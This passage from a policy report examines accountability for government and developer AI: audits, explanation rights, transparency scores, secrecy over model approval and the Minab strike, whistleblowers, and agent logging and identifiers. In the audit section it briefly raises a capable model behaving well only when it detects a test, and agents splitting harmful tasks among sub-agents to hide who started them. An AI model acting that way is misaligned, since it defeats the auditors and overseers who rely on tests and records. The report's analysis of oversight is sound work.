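- Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards, and no longer simply because it was expert.

The second change deals with a gap. If a developer updates the model behind a benefits agent and the agent starts treating irregular earnings more strictly, claimants face a new rule that nobody voted on or announced.

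Robodebt provides evidence both for and against Caputo's argument. The tribunal's rulings were scattered across many separate cases, and the royal commission later recommended publishing the important ones. Using an AI tool with access to them, a parliamentary committee could have learned within minutes that tribunal members kept rejecting the same calculation. But the Ombudsman's problem in 2017 was that an official had misled the investigators, not that there was too much to read, so a better summary of the material would still have been misleading.

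The same episode shows the risk of deferring to audits, since a favourable report from a respected outside body helped the scheme to resume. Under Caputo's third proposal, an audit could give an agency legal protection even if the auditor saw only what the agency chose to show it. Courts could reduce that risk by deferring only where the auditor had its own access to the system and to the legal advice.

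### Approving models without publishing the rules

Governments have also begun to decide which AI models companies may release. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require companies to get a licence.

Events that month made the word "voluntary" less convincing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing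 system in practice. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose information about the framework.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a published list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But those reasons don't apply to the criteria for holding back a model, the number of models officials have reviewed or the name of the official who decides. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats rival companies alike, or whether a company with friends in the administration gets an easier review.

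An ordinary licensing law would answer some of these questions, because Congress would have to debate the criteria and a company that lost its licence could usually challenge the decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review, so companies have narrower grounds for a challenge. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may not want to bring one anyway. The arrangement may still have stopped dangerous models from reaching the public too early, but voters would have to rely on the administration's word that it had.

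### The school in Minab

Secrecy has higher stakes in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many teams presumably worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

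One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to out-of-date intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

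These accounts fit very different explanations. Perhaps an old database listed the building as a military site, and the strike would have happened without any AI. Perhaps the system ranked the target highly and an officer approved it without checking. Or somebody may have checked, raised a doubt and been ignored. The remedy would be better intelligence in the first case, slower approval in the second and discipline in the third. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Congress and the public can neither know which remedy to demand nor rule out AI as a cause. Some of the findings may be properly secret, but it is hard to see why the military could not say whether the system had recommended the target.

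### Telling legislatures within 72 hours

One way to limit this kind of secrecy is to tell a few legislators in confidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring this for autonomous cyber weapons. If a government authorises a system that can start offensive cyber operations without a person approving each one, and those operations could affect civilian infrastructure, it would have to notify a security-cleared legislative committee within 72 hours.

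The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the operation and had considered whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would identify the targets and the foreseeable damage to others, but not the underlying intelligence. The committee could then question the reviewers in private, because officials find it harder to keep up a false story under questioning than to write a reassuring summary. Finally, the committee would publish a censored version of its conclusions.

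Malik and colleagues examined whether six existing oversight bodies could lawfully receive such a notice. Most have a legal right to see classified material, but the laws that grant this access often exclude the operations that the notice would describe.

| Oversight body | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
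| US congressional intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations follow a separate route |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
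| Australia's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes all particular operations, whether past, present or planned |

Of the six, only the American committees might be able to receive the notice today, and only for covert action. The US military must tell Congress within 48 hours about certain operations to kill or capture particular people, but it briefs Congress on its offensive cyber operations once a quarter. If an autonomous cyber weapon attacked a power grid in January, Congress might not hear of it until April, as one item on a long list.

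The scoring is limited because Malik and colleagues did it themselves, although they checked it with three runs of a language model, which also found that only one body clearly qualified. But the main finding depends less on the scores than on the wording of the statutes, which anyone can look up. The historical cases are less persuasive because two of the three are attacks attributed to Russia and China, where a duty to notify the legislature would probably achieve little.

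Canada offers a model for reform. A minister there can keep its security committee away from an ongoing operation if a review would do harm, but must give reasons, and the committee can review the operation once it ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation at the start, so that a record exists outside the government while the committee waits. They admit that if the duty applied only once the government found somebody responsible, the government could evade it by never making that finding, so they would tie the duty to the authorisation itself.

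Even so, a cyber weapon could finish its attack well within 72 hours, before the committee opened the notice, so the proposal would help legislators judge an operation afterwards more than control it. It also wouldn't have covered Minab, where the weapons were bombs and missiles.

Committees can instead hold public hearings, where officials and executives have to answer questions in front of voters. Hearings are most useful when members already know what to ask. A senator who has seen a record of who authorised an AI agent can ask that person why, but without the record may get only general assurances. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI from the Congress that takes office in January 2027. A subpoena for the criteria of the model-testing framework, or for the Minab findings, would be a good test of whether Congress can still get information that the administration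 doesn't want to give.

### Who writes the details of European law?

The European Union debated the AI Act in public, and elected members of the European Parliament voted on it. But the Act leaves important details open. For example, it requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify how accurate a benefits agent has to be.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to supply the technical detail. Firms don't have to follow the resulting standards, but if they follow one that the Commission has formally recognised, the law presumes that their systems meet the requirements that standard covers. Most firms will probably do this because it is safer than devising their own interpretation and defending it to a regulator.

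Leaving details to standards committees is sensible for questions such as the format of a log file, which few legislators could answer well. It is harder to defend for questions of fairness. Suppose a benefits agent wrongly stops 1% of payments to claimants born in the country and 2% of payments to those born abroad. Whether that difference is acceptable is a political question, and the committee in effect decides it, whether the standard sets a limit or only tells firms to choose and document their own. The European Parliament doesn't vote on the finished text. Committee work also takes months of unpaid expert time, which large companies can spare more easily than charities for claimants can.

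The Commission keeps some control, because it can decline to recognise an inadequate standard and, in some circumstances, write its own specifications. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that such standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing some that the Commission had refused to release. These rulings put citizens in a better position to read the rules, but not to influence them.

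The committees have affected the law's timing as well as its content. They fell behind schedule, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

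## What do explanations, public disclosure and audits reveal to outsiders?

Australians learned how Robodebt had come about only after a royal commission compelled officials to testify. Laws on explanation, disclosure and audit are meant to get such information out sooner and more cheaply. A benefits claimant can ask for an explanation of one decision, the public can read what developers and governments publish, and an auditor can examine a system on other people's behalf. They learn very different things, and an auditor who has never heard of a claimant's case may know more about what went wrong than the claimant does, even if the claimant was given a clear explanation.

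### The claimant's right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice determine how useful this right is.

The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court counted the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA didn't have to.

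The ruling could also help a claimant whose file a caseworker approved in 48 seconds. If a supplier produces the score and the office nearly always follows it, the supplier can't easily avoid the request by saying that the caseworker made the decision. It is less clear how much checking the caseworker would have to do before the decision stopped counting as automated.

The second ruling concerned how much a company must explain about an automated assessment. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that a company has to explain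 the procedure and principles it applied, but does not have to disclose the algorithm. Mathematical formulas alone would not be a sufficient explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

Companies can't withhold information from a person who requests it simply by citing trade secrets. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, although the person has to argue about material that only the company and the regulator or court have read.

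Article 86 of the AI Act also lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer for a clear explanation of an AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that the deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The right can apply even when a person makes the final decision, so the benefits office could not avoid it by adding a caseworker. But it depends on the high-risk category, and most of the rules for that category don't begin until December 2027. The explanation also comes from the deployer, which often knows less about the system than the supplier or developer does.

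### A true explanation that hides the mistake

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the algorithm's result. It is short, needs no mathematics, and reveals little about the algorithm. Even when the explanation is true, it can hide an error.

Suppose the benefits office uses a simple formula. A claimant's score rises by 0.1 for each late report of income and by 0.2 for each change of address, and the payment stops at 0.7. One claimant's file contains three late reports and two changes of address:

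3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7

The office stops the payment and explains, "With one fewer late report, you would have been paid." This is true, because the score would have been 0.6. But the office counted the claimant's only move twice, perhaps because the claimant reported it by phone and by letter. The correct score is 0.5, so the payment should have continued.

The explanation makes the mistake harder to find because it draws attention to the claimant's own lateness. This can happen without any dishonesty at the office. A program searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision will select the late report, which adds 0.1, over the change of address, which adds 0.2. The explanation could just as truthfully have cited one fewer change of address, and the claimant would probably have replied that there had been only one.

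The office could avoid this by sending a dated list of every fact it used. Under the GDPR, people can already request a copy of their personal data, but few claimants would think to do so when the explanation they have seems complete.

Even with a full list, the claimant couldn't tell whether the formula is fair. Tenants tend to move more often than homeowners, so counting a move twice as heavily as a late report may cut off many tenants who qualify, but no one can discover that from a single file.

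Counterfactuals are less exact for an AI agent because it has no formula to recalculate. The office would have to run the altered file many times. If the agent stopped the payment in 80 of 100 runs with the original file and in 30 of 100 with one fewer late report, the office could honestly say only that the claimant would probably have been paid with one fewer late report. Asking the agent for its reasons is easier, but its answer is weak evidence of how it made the decision.

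An explanation is mainly useful to someone who can act on it, for instance by appealing. Explanations may do little for trust, since the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI.

### What developers publish

Developers of advanced models usually publish a system card with each model, describing what it can do, which dangers they tested for, and what safeguards they added. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out in advance the dangerous abilities that would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework.

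A developer's system card and framework give outsiders something to compare with its conduct. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on the company's own publications. But the developer writes both documents. It chooses the tests in the system card, and it can easily follow a framework that commits it to very little.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most thorough measure of what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals its main sources of training data, reports serious security incidents or protects whistleblowers. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think this is because big companies want to avoid an embarrassing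 score but have little to gain from a high one.

Most companies publish the results of tests for abilities and risks, but those results are much harder to check. Companies often say little about their methods, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. For example, a system card might report that a model answered 95% of questions on benefits law correctly, but if the model saw those questions in training, the result may mainly show that it remembers them.

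Companies are also particularly secretive about who uses their models and with what effects. For example, the index includes a request for developers to name their five largest government contracts. A citizen is therefore unlikely to learn from the developer whether a model helps run the benefits system. A system card also describes the developer's model, not the changes a supplier later made to it.

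The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. This looks like a sharp decline, but the three editions are not strictly comparable:

- In 2024 companies could submit their own reports, including information they had never published, and this accounted for much of the rise.
- In 2025 some companies did not submit reports, and the researchers had to gather information on six of the 13 themselves.
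- The 2025 edition was also the first to change the original indicators, adding new ones on matters such as how companies acquire training data.
- The group of companies changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time.

Some of the decline in transparency scores is probably real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, a much larger drop than Amazon's two points or Anthropic's five under the same new criteria. Other evidence doesn't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The safest conclusion is that the gains of 2024 did not last, and that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosure whenever they like.

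A high score on the index also doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, or even that what it discloses is true. The index awards points for openness about water use and staff structure as well as about risks. A company could answer nearly every question and still sell an agent that confuses people who share a name.

### Government registers

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. A claimant can learn from a good register that a system exists, which anyone must know before challenging it. But a register contains only what each agency chooses to enter.

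Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit by New York's state comptroller, who checks public bodies' spending and programmes. New York City documented a record number of algorithmic tools in March 2026 but still had no complete inventory, because it relied on agencies to report their own tools. It also had no formal process for public complaints about AI. The city council has required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to handle such complaints and assess risks. The office was due by June 2026, but the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

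The national Dutch Algorithm Register has a different weakness. Its entry for Smart Check, a system Amsterdam developed to select welfare applications for investigation, is fairly detailed. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the types of data the system used, the assessments the city carried out and the stages at which employees reviewed a case. It also lists three advantages: Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, selects applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations.

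The entry marks Smart Check as out of use since September 2023 but doesn't give a reason. The pilot had contradicted all three claimed advantages, yet the entry still lists them, even though the city last changed it in September 2025. A reader could easily conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a successful system.

### What Amsterdam's openness achieved

The pilot's results are public because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined Smart Check with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The journalists had needed more than a year to get similar material from other authorities. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups. Amsterdam, by contrast, immediately disclosed everything the journalists requested and invited them to a meeting, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

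Smart Check scored each application using 15 pieces of information and flagged it for investigation if the score exceeded 0.56. The 15 did not include nationality or gender. Smart Check was a type of model designed to be explainable, so the city could see how each piece of information affected a score. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among those it did investigate.

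Before the pilot, the city ran the model on old applications and had staff investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship, but the size and even the direction of the bias depended on how one measured it. The journalists' figures for the original model show this:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
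|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. On the last, Dutch applicants do worse, because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. This can happen because investigators thought a larger share of non-Dutch applications merited a closer look, about 60% compared with 47% of Dutch ones, judging from the figures. Those judgements may themselves have been prejudiced. When such rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on every measure, so somebody has to choose which measures to prioritise.

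Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It adjusted how much weight applicants of different nationalities had in training, and most of the gap between them disappeared. But the model already wrongly flagged parents who cared for children full-time more often than other people, and that gap grew.

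The city then used the adjusted model on real applications for about three months in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased but were barely more likely to uncover a problem than before. In November the city announced it was shelving Smart Check.

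Being able to explain each score hadn't revealed the biases. They appeared only when someone added up the results for whole groups, and the last of them appeared only when the city tried the model on new applicants.

The city stopped Smart Check because of its own evaluation, so the journalists can't take the credit. The city's openness let other people check that evaluation and learn from it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments, police forces and armies around the world. Smart Check was the best documented, and the only one that officials had formally dismantled after bias audits. This doesn't prove that openness leads governments to drop bad systems, because a city willing to publish its failures may also be more willing to act on them.

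### What auditors need to see

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could become a template for auditing public algorithms. It admits that the city could have sent false numbers, though it saw no sign of this. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, which was a more practical problem.

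Audits vary a great deal in how much access the auditor gets. An auditor of the benefits agent might have any of the following:

- **Query access.** The auditor sends the agent invented files and sees what it does. This is enough to test whether changing a surname changes the decision. It isn't enough to find out how many real claimants have lost money, or whether the office runs the same version. The agent may also detect that it is being tested.
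- **Access to internals.** The auditor can examine the weights, activations, code and training data. With these, an expert could check whether the model had seen the test questions before, or suppress part of its computation to see whether the decision changes. Few people have the skills, and the model's internals won't show that a caseworker has 48 seconds per file.
- **Access to staff and documents.** The auditor can read complaints, logs, contracts and unpublished test results, and can interview the people who wrote them. This would have been the way to discover that lawyers had doubted Robodebt. But documents can be incomplete, and an employee may mislead an auditor, as an Australian official misled the Ombudsman.

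An auditor of an AI agent that handles benefits claims would probably learn more from querying it, talking to staff and reading documents than from examining the model's internals. The internals matter more for a very capable model that may behave well only when it detects a test, because the auditor then has reason to distrust both its answers and the developer's records of earlier tests.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data among the common obstacles to auditing, along with disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness to use. It also notes that auditors do not always have to publish their reports.

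Even a published report may mislead. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that regulators work from the report rather than the code, so they can check only what the auditor wrote down. It describes cases in which the published rate supported the opposite conclusion to another figure the audit had already calculated. An auditor of Smart Check could have misled regulators in this way by publishing only the last row of the table.

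### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined compliance with Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. In the study, 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so an outsider can't tell an employer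 that has no such tool from one that is hiding an audit.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach that figure, but an employer with a lower ratio might still risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day rather than publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits are therefore probably not typical.

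A good ratio can also hide a problem at a particular firm, because the city's rules let several employers that use the same tool rely on an audit of their combined data, under certain conditions. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. The first selects 500 men and 300 women, a ratio of 0.6. The second selects 300 men and 400 women, a ratio of 0.75. Together they select 800 men and 700 women, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.875, even though each employer's own ratio is below 0.8.

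New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's audit of enforcement in the law's first two years. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

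The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. That is disappointing because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

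### Who pays the auditor?

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor with no financial stake in the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. Auditors may also have too little access to find problems. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or software.

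There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters how auditors are paid. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Software is harder to measure than pollution, which probably gives an auditor more room to please the client.

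Illinois could apply this lesson. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Only a few companies are large enough to fall under the law, so an auditor who loses one as a client loses much of the market. Paying auditors from a common fund would reduce the pressure to please clients. The audits will reveal little about weaknesses in a developer's safety framework if auditors only have to confirm that the developer followed it.

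Trade secrets are a better reason to limit publication than to limit an auditor's access. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect everything and publish only the conclusions, much as a judge can read secret material in a dispute like Dun & Bradstreet's. The public then has to trust the auditor's conclusions, which makes it more important that the audited company doesn't choose the auditor.

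### People on the inside

Auditors mostly find what they think to ask for. An employee may know about a failed test or an ignored warning that is not in any document the auditor requested. Sandra Palmen's warning to the Dutch tax authority remained unknown to the public for three years.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has raised doubts about how freely such researchers can speak. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

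The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, also reports both accounts without settling which is right.

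Outsiders can't settle the dispute either without seeing the messages. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks confidential information, even if that person works on safety. But whoever is right, the case matters for audits, because cautious employees will say less to an invited evaluator if they don't know what they may disclose. The researchers fear that how OpenAI has communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

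*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. Their letter doesn't bind the company. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers, but only if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add approved auditors to it and let them interview staff without a manager present. Illinois has until 2028 to settle this, and its auditors will learn little from employees who think they could be fired for answering frankly.

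## What records would trace an action back to the people behind it?

Good records made at the time of an action let auditors and tribunals rely less on what employees will tell them. These records provide traceability, the ability to follow an action back to the system, instructions, permissions and people behind it. A good log would show that the benefits agent had opened the wrong person's file and who had given it the power to stop payments.

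### A record of one stopped payment

A useful record identifies the agent and its version, the person who authorised it, and the permissions it had. It also contains the agent's instructions, the information it received, each use of a software tool and the result, any approvals, and the time of each event. For a claimant named A. Morgan, a shortened version might look like this:

| Entry | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
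|---|---|---|
| Case T-5821, claimant number 20417 | Which entries belong together? | Whether any are missing |
| Eligibility agent, copy 17, software version 4.2, model version of 12 January | Which system acted? | Whether that version was good enough |
| Authorised on 1 February by the head of payments | Who put the agent to work? | Whether the head of payments understood the risks |
| May read three databases and stop payments of up to 900 a month, until 30 June | Was the agent allowed to do this? | Whether it should have been |
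| Instruction: stop payments to people who no longer qualify under policy 7 | What was it told to do? | Whether policy 7 follows the law |
| 10:02:11: searched for "A. Morgan", found two files, opened the second | What information did it use? | Why it chose the second file |
| 10:02:40: file shows a move abroad | What evidence supported the stop? | Whether the evidence was about the right person |
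| 10:02:44: stopped the payment; payment system confirmed at 10:02:45 | What did it do, and did it take effect? | What happened to the claimant afterwards |
| Approval: none required | Did a person check? | Whether a person would have noticed the mistake |

The tribunal can find the error by comparing the claimant number in the second file with 20417. It also learns that the agent searched by name when it could have searched by number, which the supplier can fix. Finally, it knows which senior official let the agent act alone, and that official is a better person to question than whoever answers the claimant's phone call.

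Many logs leave out the entries about people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually cover technical events such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, while many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Without the entries about people, the tribunal would know that the agent opened the wrong file but not who decided nobody needed to check.

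It also matters who writes each entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that users, agents and outside services each record their own part. They describe four types of record:

- Interaction records contain instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Action records show what the agent did, as observed where the action took effect. The payment system would record the request it received, whatever the agent reported sending.
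- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show how permissions changed, for example when an official raised the 900 limit.

A shared case number links the records, even when different organisations hold them. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Linked records would show where the request for a cheap fare got lost. They could also help when a benefits office, its supplier and a developer blame one another, if all three kept records.

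### Identifying the agent

A model's name is not enough to identify an agent, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifying each instance, such as a single chat session. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also lets people look up information about other planes of the same type.

Identifiers for instances are especially useful when an agent creates other agents for parts of its job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an identifier could link these sub-agents to the original, so that splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces wouldn't hide who started it. An identifier would also let the benefits office suspend only the copy making mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical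 agents. It also recommends that organisations assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that they don't have to look for a single culprit afterwards.

An identifier doesn't establish that an agent had permission to act. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service learns very little about whether to allow a request from knowing which software made it. A service can also check that an agent has authority without learning the name of the person who granted it.

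### Recording who gave permission

Many online services manage permissions with a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give an app access to, say, their calendar without sharing their password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the person to the app. But an agent may act hours after the person consents and pass part of its job to another agent.

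Developers can get around this by letting the agent use a person's login. But if the benefits agent logs in as a caseworker, the payment system will record that the caseworker stopped the payment, and an innocent employee may have to answer for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends explicit delegation instead, where the agent presents a token, a digital pass that identifies both the agent and the person who delegated authority to it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the user first registers the agent with an identity provider and then gives it such a token.

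When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, it should pass on only the authority the sub-agent needs. In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records, an agent lets a sub-agent send emails for 29 minutes and do nothing else. Each delegation adds a link to the chain, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier links. *AI Identity* reports that such chains still had no standard format, which makes it hard for one company to read another's.

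In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation before one such email. But the firm's policy required an approval that named the recipient and the attachment, and the separate server that issues approvals had no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

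The benefits office could have the same problem if a caseworker clicks "OK" in the agent's own window. The click may have covered a different claimant, or the agent's software may have logged it wrongly. A signed approval that names the claimant and the amount is much stronger evidence. But even this can't show whether the caseworker read the file or, as Zhao acknowledges, what they understood.

### Signatures, attestations and draft standards

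A digital signature ties a record to a secret key. If the payment system signs its confirmation, the office can't alter the confirmation later without invalidating the signature. The signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for the record, but the record may still be false.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would add two other forms of evidence. An attestation is a signed statement about a record. The strongest kind includes evidence of which software was running when the record was made and how it was configured. This could show that the benefits agent was running version 4.2. A transparency log is a list that participants can add to but not edit. It issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny the record existed in that form.

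Their proposal is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and this one expires on 11 March 2027. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a logging format for conversations between people and agents.

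None of these drafts is a standard. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session at an IETF meeting as a step towards a working group, and the IETF declined the request on 6 July. It did hold an exploratory session in San Francisco in November, but it stated in the agenda that this was not a working group meeting and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. A supplier can truthfully say that its logs follow a draft, but this doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed them.

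### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Several of these proposals use a hash chain to protect old entries. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. Each fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

In a simplified example, three log entries are the numbers 12, 30 and 45. Each entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of the number you get by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7 and adding the new entry. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

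| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries | 12 | 30 | 45 |
| Original fingerprints | 12 | 14 | 43 |
| Fingerprints if the first entry becomes 13 | 13 | 21 | 92 |

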